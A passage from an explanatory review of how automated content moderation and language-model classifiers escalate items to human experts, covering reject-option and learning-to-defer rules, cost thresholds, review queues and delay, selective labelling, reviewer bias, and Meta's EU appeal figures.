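The oldest form of this rule does not include an expert. It comes from Chow's work on pattern recognition systems that could decline to classify an input, and *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for declining. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises that rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed cost of abstaining. With the prices above, that means escalating whenever *p* is greater than *R*/*C*, or 10%. Both items in the table would go to the expert, because a fixed cost does not account for the expert being better at judging one than the other.

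If the probabilities used in Chow's rule are accurate, an operator can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different cut-offs, without any labels. For example, if raising the cut-off from a 10% to a 12% chance of error makes the system accept another 3% of all items, about 11% of those verdicts will be wrong, which adds roughly 0.33 percentage points to the error rate. The operator could use this method to estimate how many mistakes never reach the experts, but the estimate will be too low if the model is overconfident on harmful items.

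*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states the same rule for language models that decide for themselves when to ask a person. If the person is always right, the model should act only when its confidence is at least 1 − *R*/*C*, which is 90% when a review costs $5 and an error costs $50. The paper proves that any constant bias in the model's confidence raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias in the same direction raises it further. A model that overstates its accuracy by eight points would act on verdicts that are only 82% likely to be right. Acting on such a verdict costs $9 on average, compared with $5 for a review.

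They then measured the thresholds of eight models on records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, films and the toxicity of Wikipedia comments. For each case, the model was told how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind, then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. Under the escalation rule, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost eleven times as much. On the fitted line, two other models would have escalated more than half of their predictions even at a stated accuracy of 100%.

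Including the costs in the prompt didn't reliably fix this. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju specified that an error cost four times as much as a review, Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices rose only from 62% to 64%. It reached 79% when the model could also reason at length first. Training the model to write out the cost calculation made its choices almost perfect, but when the prompt didn't state the model's accuracy, it made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. A developer can more simply have ordinary code make the comparison and use the model only for a verdict and a confidence score, though that score can still be poorly calibrated. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was nearly right, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It overestimated its accuracy by up to 27 points on some groups of Wikipedia comments and underestimated it by up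 to 38 points on some loans.

### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) added the expert's own mistakes to the rule and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a model is bad at detecting an unpigmented form of melanoma, and the doctor it works with is even worse. Chow's rule would pass these patients to the doctor because the model is unsure, whereas learning to defer keeps them with the model. The two methods are equivalent when the expert's expected loss is the same on every item, because a constant expert error rate simply adds to the cost of a review. In the earlier example, if the expert were wrong on 5% of every kind of item, the cut-off would rise from 10% to 15%.

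In one experiment, Madras and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who had information the model lacked, but they reversed 30% of the decisions about one group of people to make the decision-maker unreliable about that group. The decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model, yet the best combination of the two beat either alone, because the model learned to send the decision-maker mostly cases from the other group. A model that considered only its own confidence did not gain in this way. The first tenth of the cases it sent were hardly more useful than the last tenth.

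If reviews are free and all mistakes are equally serious, the rule reduces to deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* and show how to train a model to follow it. They add a "defer" output to the model's possible answers. Training rewards the correct answer on each item, and also rewards "defer" if the expert got that item right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the highest-scoring output is the optimal choice. Their framework also allows a fee for each review. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the cost of deferral as a fixed fee plus a penalty if the expert is wrong, which is the *R* + *eC* of the escalation rule.

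A limited model that learns to classify and to defer at the same time can concentrate on the items it will decide itself. In 200 simulations with a model too simple to fit all the data, this joint training beat deferring based on separate estimates of the model's and the expert's accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The advantage almost disappeared on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. With a simulated expert who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, joint training reached 92.9% accuracy and separate estimates reached 92.4%, compared with about 89.5% for the classifier alone.

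The average result can improve while the result for one group gets worse. In the same test, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system used separate confidence estimates to choose between the classifier and the expert for each tweet, the gap was 45 points. The escalation rule minimises total cost but does not prevent the remaining errors from falling mostly on one group.

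Assuming reviews are free can also make a method look better than it is. Mozannar and Sontag tested image classification with human labels for only a small part of the data. Their method reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for separate estimates, but it deferred 48% of images instead of 21%. Per 1,000 images, that is about 278 extra reviews to avoid 12 errors. At $5 a review and $50 an error, the extra reviews would cost $1,390 and save $600.

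Applying any of these methods to judgments of harm requires knowing how often the expert is wrong on each kind of item. Measuring that takes examples with both an expert verdict and an independent record of the right answer, and such a record rarely exists for whether a post breaks a rule. If a platform treats the expert's verdict as the right answer, the expert's measured error rate is zero by definition. Learning to defer then reduces to Chow's rule, and item 2 goes to the expert after all.

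### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The rule so far puts the same price on every error, which suits few harm policies. Let *q* be the probability that an item is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The expert misses a share *m* of harmful items and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. The platform then has three expected costs to compare:

| Action | Expected cost |
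|---|---|
| Leave the item up | q × M |
| Remove it | (1 − q) × F |
| Send it to the expert | R + q × m × M + (1 − q) × f × F |

Choosing the cheapest action at each value of *q* produces two thresholds, with review between them. Madras and colleagues use such a pair of cut-offs in their simplest method, and platforms commonly do the same with their automated scores. With a review at $5 and a false alarm at $50, the thresholds are:

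| | Leave up without review | Send to the expert | Remove without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs $50; the expert is never wrong | q below 10% | 10% to 90% | above 90% |
| A miss costs $500; the expert is never wrong | q below 1% | 1% to 90% | above 90% |
| A miss costs $500; the expert misses 20% and wrongly flags 5% | q below 1.9% | 1.9% to 29% | above 29% |

If a miss would do ten times as much harm, the bottom threshold falls tenfold, so the expert sees many items that are 97% or 98% likely to be harmless. An expert queue for grave harms should therefore contain mostly false alarms, and a high share of them is a poor reason to cut the queue.

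The expert's own mistakes matter more when an item is more likely to be a real threat. At even odds, removing the item costs $25 on average, while sending it to an expert who misses one threat in five costs $56.25, mostly because the expert will sometimes restore a real threat. Removal is cheaper if these prices are right, but half the posts removed at these odds would be harmless. The platform could instead require stronger evidence before an expert clears an item that arrived with a high score, which would reduce *m* but raise *f*.

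### Predicting the first tier's mistakes

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) applied cost-based escalation to content moderation. Most of them work at Zefr, which checks online content for advertisers. They trained a second, much simpler model to estimate how likely a language model's verdict was to be right, and sent the verdict to a person when that likelihood was too low.

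The language model answers with a single digit: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the definition is. The second model draws on several kinds of signal:

- token probabilities for the possible answers, including the highest probability, its lead over the runner-up and the entropy (how evenly the probability is spread);
- the confidence that the language model states, both as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five bands from very low to very high;
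- whether the language model chose 2 or 3 instead of a plain verdict.

The last kind of signal also indicates why a judgment is uncertain. Bachar and colleagues propose sending items with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using items with an inconclusive definition to revise the policy. They left out signals from step-by-step reasoning because asking for it made the language models more confident without making their confidence more accurate.

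The second model is a ridge regression, which takes a weighted sum of the signals and penalises large weights during training. Many of the signals measure nearly the same thing, so without the penalty the regression could give them huge weights that offset each other on the training data and fail on new items. A calibration step turns the sum into a probability that the verdict is right. Bachar and colleagues tried escalation thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on items set aside for the purpose, kept the cheapest, which was usually near 0.5, and applied it to the test items.

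The experiments used two datasets. The first has 1,680 English texts that OpenAI published with labels for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and each pairing of a text with a label counts as a separate item. The second has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and content for children. The experiments tested nine language models, all from generations well behind today's best, and seven of them have results on the texts. The baselines were triggers that each use one token-probability signal.

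On the texts, the second model ranked errors better than any single signal for all seven language models. The gain in AUC, here the chance that a right verdict scores higher than a wrong one, ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-4o to 9.9 for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-4o mini, the cheapest simple trigger (the lead over the runner-up) led to 331 escalations at a reported cost of $132, while the second model led to 148 at $38. The paper puts the cost of trusting every verdict at $127, and so presents the simple trigger as worse than no review and the second model as a saving of 70%.

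Results on the videos were mixed. The reported cost for GPT-4o mini fell from $37 to $22, but for the Llama model and the two Qwen models, the new method was no cheaper than the best simple trigger. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the new method ranked errors worse, with an AUC of 68% instead of 75%, yet the reported cost fell from $51 to $40. The method escalated only 20 items instead of 90, and reviewing fewer items was often the best way to save money at the study's prices.

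### Recalculating the savings

The reported costs come from this formula:

cost = M × (errors missed) + (R − M) × (errors caught) + R × (correct verdicts reviewed)

*M* is the cost of an error and *R* is the cost of a review, and the formula assumes that reviewers are always right. Catching an error already lowers the total by removing it from the missed errors, but the middle term subtracts *M* again. Taken literally, the formula makes a caught error more profitable than a correct verdict, so a company could cut its costs by using a worse model whose mistakes were easy to spot.

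The effect on the results is large. The published scores and escalation counts for GPT-4o mini fit a test set of 900 verdicts, of which 150 were wrong. The new method caught 105 errors in its 148 reviews and missed 45. The simple trigger caught 117 in 331 reviews and missed 33. Putting these counts into the formula gives two equations:

148R − 60M = 38

331R − 84M = 132

Their solution is about $0.94 for an error and $0.64 for a review. Charging for each missed error and each review once, with no credit for caught errors, gives the totals in the table, along with totals at two other sets of prices:

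| | No review | Simple trigger | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Errors missed | 150 | 33 | 45 |
| Reviews that caught an error | – | 35% | 71% |
| Cost as reported | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Cost with each item charged once | $141 | $243 | $137 |
| Cost if an error is $50 and a review $5 | $7,500 | $3,305 | $2,990 |
| Cost if an error is $500 and a review $5 | $75,000 | $18,155 | $23,240 |

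At the study's own prices, the saving over no review shrinks from 70% to about 3%. The reported $127 fits 135 errors at $0.94 each. The conference version by Bachar and colleagues does give 135 as the number of errors in the test set, but the extended version gives 150, and only 150 fits the scores for GPT-4o mini. The extended version also reports costs at other price ratios, but these cannot settle the matter, because this model's costs fall and then rise as reviews become more expensive. With a fixed set of decisions, they could only rise.

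The saving is so small because review is expensive relative to errors. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so even with perfect reviewers, escalation reduces the total cost only if more than 64% of the escalated verdicts are wrong. With the costs that fit the GPT-4o mini results, the break-even point is slightly higher, at 68%. Of the verdicts the new method escalates, 71% are wrong, which is just above break-even, and five mistakes by reviewers would wipe out the saving. The simple trigger is far below break-even, since only 35% of the verdicts it escalates are wrong.

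Because of the double counting, the formula also makes escalation look worthwhile once an error is more than 32% likely, which is half the true break-even point. A threshold chosen to minimise the reported cost therefore sends too many items to reviewers.

The improvement in ranking does not depend on the formula. Among the verdicts that nobody reviewed, 6.0% were wrong with the new method and 5.8% with the simple trigger, so the new method had nearly the same selective risk with fewer than half the reviews. It may do worse on live traffic because Bachar and colleagues removed many correct verdicts from the data to balance it. If only 5% of verdicts were wrong and the method caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the test, about 39% of its reviews would find an error. At the study's prices, using the method would then cost more than not reviewing.

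In those prices, the cost of a review is the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly wage, and the cost of an error is the revenue lost when customers leave. Neither includes harm to the person a post threatens or to users whose posts are removed. At $50 per error and $5 per review, both triggers cut the total cost by more than half compared with no review, and the new method is still the cheaper of the two.

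If each error costs $500, the order reverses in favor of the simple trigger. It catches 12 more errors for 183 more reviews, or about 15 reviews per extra error, so it saves money whenever an error costs more than about 15 times as much as a review. The new method could also catch more errors with a stricter threshold, so the simple trigger isn't better in general. But the reversal means that a threshold tuned to the cost of losing customers would be far too lenient for a system meant to catch instructions for making a pathogen.

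## Expert capacity, queues and delay

Catching more errors takes more reviews, and a team can do only so many in an hour. The cost rule for a single item treats the burden of a review as fixed, but in a busy system that burden depends on how many items are already waiting, because each escalated item also delays those behind it.

### Delay in a single queue

Suppose a team of experts clears 100 items an hour on average and takes them in order of arrival. Items arrive at random moments, and some take longer to judge than others. In the simplest standard model of such a queue, the mean time from an item's arrival to the expert's decision, in hours, is

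1 / (items cleared per hour − items arriving per hour)

Multiplying this time by the arrival rate gives the average number of items in the system, a rule called Little's law.

| Arrivals per hour | Mean time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 minutes | 4 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 99 |
| 100 or more | keeps growing | keeps growing |

The delay comes from cases arriving irregularly. After a burst of arrivals, a team that can review 20 more cases an hour than it usually receives soon catches up, while a team that can review only one more can stay behind for days.

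Suppose that the items are posts, which stay visible while they wait and get 1,000 views an hour for 24 hours. The first tier judges 10,000 posts an hour and escalates 95 of them, of which 30% are harmful. A slight change to the threshold would raise the escalation rate from 0.95% to 0.99%, or four more posts an hour. Only 10% of those four are harmful, because their scores were less worrying. The change has these effects:

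| Views of harmful posts, per hour | 95 escalated | 99 escalated |
|---|---|---|
| While they wait for an expert | 5,700 | 28,900 |
| Because nobody reviews the other four posts | 9,600 | 0 |
| Total | 15,300 | 28,900 |

Reviewing four more posts an hour nearly doubles the number of times people see a harmful post. Hiding every post until an expert looked at it would prevent the views in the first row, but about 70% of the hidden posts would be harmless.

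A fixed threshold also can't suit both a busy day and a quiet night. If it sends the team 110 posts an hour for 12 hours and 70 an hour for the next 12, the average is 90, which is below the team's capacity of 100. But by evening 120 posts are waiting, and the last of them will wait 72 minutes. The team clears this backlog in four hours and could then do another 240 reviews before morning, but the threshold is too strict to send it those extra posts. A drop in staffing, including permanent cuts, has the same effect as a rise in arrivals.

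A simulation at Facebook showed a similar jump in delay. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator, which the company used to test changes to its review system. It replayed past review jobs together with reviewers' schedules and skills and the views that each post collected. A live experiment would have been hard to interpret, because reviewers work on several queues and a change to one affects the others. One simulated change gave reviewers in Texas an extra queue. Their work rose from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, out of 1,660 available, and the mean time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. With about 3% more work, decisions took seven times as long on average, close to the eightfold rise that the simple formula gives.

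### Classify, admit, schedule

Lykouris and Weng replace the fixed threshold with a rule that depends on the queue. Their model divides time into short periods, and the system makes up to three decisions about each post.

The system classifies each new post, keeping it up if posts of that type are harmless on balance and removing it otherwise. This provisional verdict takes effect at once and stands unless a reviewer reverses it.

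The system then decides whether to admit the post to the review queue. Let *r* be the average loss per period from relying on the provisional verdict for posts of this type, and let *ℓ* be the post's lifetime, the number of periods in which people would view it. Without a review, the expected loss over the post's lifetime is *rℓ*. The system admits the post if

β × r × ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

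The left side is the loss a review would avoid, and the right side is the delay one more post would cause. The factor β puts the two on the same scale. Lykouris and Weng set it to one divided by the square root of the product of the number of types and the longest lifetime. With two types and a longest lifetime of 5,000 periods, β is 0.01. If *r* is 0.4 for a type with that lifetime, the system admits new posts of that type as long as no more than 20 are waiting. If *r* is 0.1, the limit is five. The system therefore admits posts in a quiet hour that it would turn away in a busy one, and nobody has to forecast arrivals or adjust a threshold.

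The last decision is scheduling. When a reviewer is free, the system multiplies the number of posts waiting in each type by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. It then gives the reviewer the oldest post of the type with the highest result.

Platforms usually send reviewers the posts with borderline scores. Lykouris and Weng agree that this is the best use of reviewers' time when harm varies equally within every type of post, but often it varies more in some types than in others. Suppose that half the posts of one type do harm of 0.1 per period and the other half have a benefit of 0.1. This type is exactly on the border, but an automatic verdict loses only 0.05 per post per period on average. In another type, 95% of posts have a benefit of 1 and 5% do harm of 10. These posts are beneficial on average, so their score is not borderline, but keeping them all loses an average of 0.5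 per post per period. Reviewing one of them therefore prevents ten times as much expected loss as reviewing a borderline post with the same lifetime.

Lykouris and Weng compare policies by regret, defined here as the average loss per period beyond that of an ideal plan with the same reviewers, advance knowledge of arrivals and no waiting. In one of their examples, a post arrives every period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. The ideal plan reviews half the posts. A policy with no human review incurs the expected loss on every post. A policy that sends every post to reviewers, in order of arrival, does almost as badly, because the queue grows until each post's lifetime ends before a reviewer reaches it.

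For both policies, regret grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime, so posts that stay in circulation four times as long cause four times the regret. The same is true of any fixed threshold in the worst case, since all the arriving posts may be of a type that it never admits. With the queue-dependent rule, regret grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, so a fourfold increase in lifetime at most doubles it. Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic policy can guarantee slower growth. These bounds give little indication of the size of the regret on a particular platform.

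They also simulated 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two. The regret of the queue-dependent rule stayed close to zero, while five other policies did much worse. One of these adjusted its admissions to the true arrival rates and staffing in every period, but this did not make up for ignoring the current length of the queue.

The same reasoning applies to confidence thresholds. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. Their main experiments assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 per period to each question in the queue. If there were no penalty for waiting, the model should pass a question to an expert whenever its own answer is less than 75% likely to be right. If experts finish about one review every three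 periods, the best threshold under their formula is 69% or lower, and it falls further as the queue grows.

### Learning only from escalated items

The queue-dependent rule requires knowing how much harm each type of post does. In practice a platform learns this from reviewers' verdicts, which it gets only for the posts it escalates. Because of this selective labelling, the first tier learns from a sample that excludes the posts it was confident about, so its confident mistakes can persist because reviewers never see them.

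Lykouris and Weng give an extreme example of this, using texts and videos. Half of the texts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the system starts with no information about videos. It takes a common approach to learning under uncertainty and assumes that reviewing an unfamiliar type is as valuable as the evidence allows, so it admits videos to the queue. But texts have a lifetime ten times as long, so the system admits many more of them. Because the backlog of texts is always longer, every free reviewer gets a text. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, roughly 38,000 videos arrived and reviewers saw none of them, so the system had no evidence against videos and left them all up.

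The solution is to reserve some reviews for learning. When the evidence leaves it unclear whether a type of post is harmful on balance, the system puts one post of that type in a special queue, which reviewers handle first. This queue never holds more than one post, and the number of posts that pass through it grows only with the logarithm of time, so learning takes up a shrinking share of reviewers' work. Lykouris and Weng prefer this to setting aside a fixed part of the workforce for labelling, which can't adapt to changing arrivals and can waste capacity. In the simulation, the system with the special queue soon learned that videos were harmful.

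This method works only for types that the system can tell apart. If a new code word turns a few posts of a familiar type into threats, the average for that type hardly changes and the special queue stays empty. To find such posts, reviewers must also check some items that the first tier treats as settled. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a related check, which chose posts for human review by their type, their number of views so far and whether their violation score was below a set level. As the check sent more posts to reviewers, fewer severe violations remained misclassified.

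Selective labelling can also distort estimates of a model's accuracy. Saketos and colleagues had language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. The system had to learn how accurate the model was at each confidence level using only the questions it passed to experts. If the first three answers reviewed at some level all happen to be right, the estimated accuracy is 100%, so the system stops sending answers at that level to experts and never gets the labels that would correct the estimate.

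Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the evidence. With the settings of their main experiments, their formula treats three right answers out of three as an accuracy of about 1%, and 100 out of 100 as 87%, so the system keeps requesting labels until the evidence justifies stopping. This mattered most on medical questions, where the confidence scores were nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A system that took the scores at face value had 20 to 65 times as much regret as the best learning method. Taking them at face value worked about as well as the main learning algorithm on two sets of mathematics questions, where the scores were more informative.

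### If reviewers make mistakes

In both models, a human reviewer always sees the true answer, and Lykouris and Weng list imperfect reviewers as an open question. If reviewers make mistakes, *rℓ* overstates the value of a review, especially for types of post that people find hard to judge. The queue can then fill with posts on which experts do little better than the first tier.

Reviewers' mistakes also bias the first tier's verdicts, and more labels do not correct the bias. Suppose that 55% of the posts of some type are harmful, and that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The better provisional verdict is then to remove every post of that type. But if reviewers miss 20% of the harmful posts and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones, they will call only 46% of the posts harmful. The system will then classify the type as harmless on balance and leave up every post that nobody reviews.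 Further reviews reduce the uncertainty around the wrong figure, until the system stops sending such posts to the special queue.

### Which item goes first

When reviewers can't reach everything in time, the order of the queue determines which items stay visible longest. Volunteer moderators on Reddit order their queues in many ways, according to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025). Some start with posts reported by people and then turn to those flagged by software. Others work from oldest to newest but take severe cases first, and some aim only to empty the queue.

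*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three formulas for ranking items on large platforms. LinkedIn has ranked posts by the probability that they break a rule. Meta has multiplied that probability by the number of views in the latest period. QUEST also tested multiplying it by the number of future views.

Gocmen and colleagues give an example showing that it can be better to wait before reviewing an item. In each period one text and one video arrive, equally likely to be harmful, and reviewers have time for one item. Each text gets 2,000 views in each of five periods. Each video gets 3,000 views in its first period. Half of the videos then get no more views, and the other half go viral and get 6,000 views in each of the next four periods. A new video ranks above a new text on both current views (3,000 against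 2,000) and expected total views (15,000 against 10,000). Under either ranking, reviewers would never reach the texts, which would collect an average of 10,000 views per period without review. If reviewers instead wait one period and then review only the videos that go viral, every video gets 3,000 views before that point, but reviewers can take a text half the time, so the average number of views without review falls to 8,000 per period.

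Their practical version of this idea multiplies the probability of a violation by the sum of the latest views and a capped forecast of future views. The cap stops a small chance of an enormous audience from dominating the ranking. They tested it on the viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, to which they assigned violation probabilities at random. With enough reviewers for 1–20% of the queue, the method cut views of violating videos by at least 3.6% compared with the two formulas that use views. It matched those formulas' results with 11–20% fewer reviewer hours. The method would have done much better with perfect knowledge of future views, so much of the remaining loss comes from not knowing which videos will become popular.

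None of these formulas includes severity. Makhijani and colleagues do include it in a measure they call review value, which is roughly the bad experiences a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. A short review of a severe post with a growing audience scores highest. But any formula that multiplies by views works badly when a single reader could cause the harm. A private chatbot answer with working instructions for making a pathogen has an audience of one, so it could rank behind thousands of popular insults unless its severity score is extremely high.

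Ordering by importance also means some items may never get a review. QUEST compared two ways of sharing reviewers among 51 queues in three groups, A, B and C, with most of the valuable jobs in A and C. Strict ranking always finished A before starting B, and B before starting C. The other method gave 60% of reviews to A and C together and 40% to B. Strict ranking prevented more harm for the effort when reviewers were scarce, but the 60:40 split did better with more reviewers because they also reached the jobs in C. In another test, giving more weight to waiting time reduced missed deadlines but slowed the review of escalated jobs. The published plots use simulated data and omit the real scale, so they show only the direction of these effects.

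### Workload, exposure and accuracy

Thresholds and ordering also change the mix of items experts see, which can affect how well they judge them. A queue for grave harms will probably hold mostly false alarms, and people tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare (the prevalence effect in psychology).

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of them on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate further, because voting amplifies the more common answer, which here was wrong. Adding reviewers therefore doesn't correct a bias they all share.

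Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, which mixes in test images with known answers and tells workers whether they got them right. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when 50% of the test images showed them instead of 20%, and when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. A moderation team could similarly add known harmful items to an expert queue, though experts would spend some time reviewing them. But the evidence comes from students and crowd workers looking at cells, and experts on harmful content may behave differently.

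Another way to change the mix is to remove harmless items before reviewers see them. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes using a language model to filter queues that contain mostly harmless items, such as those filled by unreliable user reports. This would shorten the queue and might also weaken the prevalence effect. But reviewers would never see a harmful item the model filtered out, so the proposal requires the model to pass on a minimum share of harmful items.

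Repeated exposure to a claim can make reviewers more likely to believe it. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 199 professional moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines. The moderators rated how interesting some COVID-19 headlines were, and later judged the accuracy of those headlines and some new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, and the effect was similar for true and false headlines. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, repetition did not increase belief in false headlines among those who judged accuracy when they first saw them. Moderators who check facts may therefore already have some protection, while those who screen the same posts for violence or nudity have less reason to ask whether a claim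 is true.

There is less evidence on fatigue, and it is less consistent. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that long-term crowd workers maintained their accuracy and became faster. But those workers could stop whenever they felt tired, which a moderator on a fixed shift can't do. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found results in hate speech labelling that suggest fatigue, but did not test for it directly.

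Attempts to make the work less distressing can also reduce capacity. In *HateBuffer* (2025), softening the wording of hate speech before moderators read it did not change their measured fatigue and made the task take longer, although interviews suggested it could support their mental well-being. In a queue with 95 arrivals an hour, slowing reviews from 100 to 96 an hour would raise the mean delay from 12 minutes to an hour.

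## Escalation on social platforms and in chatbot abuse monitoring

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, large platforms must publish how many items they remove, how many removals people appeal and how many they reverse. Facebook's figures show in unusual detail how a working system divides decisions between software, reviewers and appeals. Chatbot companies publish much less, but after a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI disclosed how one escalated case had moved through its reviewers.

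### Who decides at Meta

Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, comments and other unpaid items in the EU between January and June 2025, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Software removed 19.3 million of these (81%). Some of this software compares new items with material that Meta has already found to break a rule. AI classifiers assess material that nobody has reviewed, and they can also leave an item up but show it to fewer people.

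The share of removals made by software depends on the rule. It was 99% for spam but only 11% for violence and incitement, the rule Meta's reviewers applied to the reply about Kishida.

About 4,600 of Meta's reviewers worldwide handle material that needs no knowledge of a language, such as nudity. Others work by language, and Facebook and Instagram have 3,045 for Spanish, 635 for German, three for Estonian and one for Maltese. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), some of Meta's moderators work for outside companies such as Accenture. Reviewers may need guidance from specialised staff for complex decisions, which takes longer. Meta's published counts don't separate these decisions from the ones general reviewers make on their own, so readers can't tell from them how often a specialist changes a verdict.

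The Oversight Board sits above all these tiers. Its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes the Board as an independent body of 21 human rights experts. A group that small can hear only a tiny fraction of disputes, so most of its influence must come from changing the rules and procedures that the lower tiers follow. Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reports that it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them, which includes recommendations it may study and then decline.

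### Appeals and reversals

People appealed 2.25 million of Facebook's removals in the first half of 2025, and Meta restored 786,034 items, or 35%. Over two years, platforms in the EU reversed a slightly lower share, 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

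Facebook's average hides large differences between rules. The percentages below come from Meta's counts:

| Rule | Removals | Made by software | Appeals | Restored after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% | 56,000 | 46% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,000 | 71% | 86,000 | 41% |
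| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |
| All rules | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.3 million | 35% |

Appeals succeed least often for hate, bullying and threats, where people make at least half of the removals. People may judge such items more accurately than software does, but a second reviewer may also repeat the first one's mistake, as happened with the Kishida reply. Meta's figures fit both explanations, though the speed of appeals gives some support to the second. On Facebook and Instagram, the median appeal got a decision within 0.9 hours, including any wait, which leaves little time for the research into context that Meta's specialists can do.

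Appeals also miss many mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten of its removals worldwide was wrong. In the EU, the items Facebook restored after appeals amounted to 3.3% of its removals. If one in ten of those removals was also wrong, appeals corrected about a third of the mistakes. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods and regions and because, as Meta notes, not every restoration corrects an error.

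By mid-2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This measure, which Meta calls enforcement precision, covers only false positives, so a platform could raise it by removing just the most obvious violations.

People who want a post taken down have less success than people who want one restored. In the same six months of 2025, users challenged 1.94 million decisions to leave up unpaid content they had reported. Meta reversed 190,252 of those decisions, or 10%, and removed the content. Many of the original reports may have had no merit, so the gap does not prove that Meta is worse at correcting false negatives.

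Meta also publishes the share of automated actions that it later reverses. The overall rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%, but for ordinary Facebook content it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. Every EU language was above the overall rate, so that rate must include many other actions that Meta rarely reverses. The number of reviewers does not explain the differences. The rate was 6.4% in Estonian, which had three reviewers, and 23.1% in Italian, which had 343. A low rate may mean that the software is accurate, that few people appeal or that reviewers seldom change the software's decision.

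Europeans can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, and accepts complaints about harmful posts left up as well as about removals (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In the first half of 2025, these bodies sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook and reversed the company's verdict in 295 of them, or 60%. Across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the European Commission reports that they reversed the platform's verdict in 52% of closed cases.

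These rates come from a small number of disputes that people chose to pursue, so they are weak evidence about the millions of other decisions. Still, independent reviewers often disagree with the platform on the disputes that reach them. The outside bodies have less power than the Oversight Board, and Meta reports implementing their decisions in only 32% of disputes.

### Language models replace reviewers

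Meta first used large language models to shorten the queue for human review. In 2025, the models began to screen out some posts that the company was "highly confident" broke no rules, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. Reviewers could then spend more time on posts that were more likely to break the rules.

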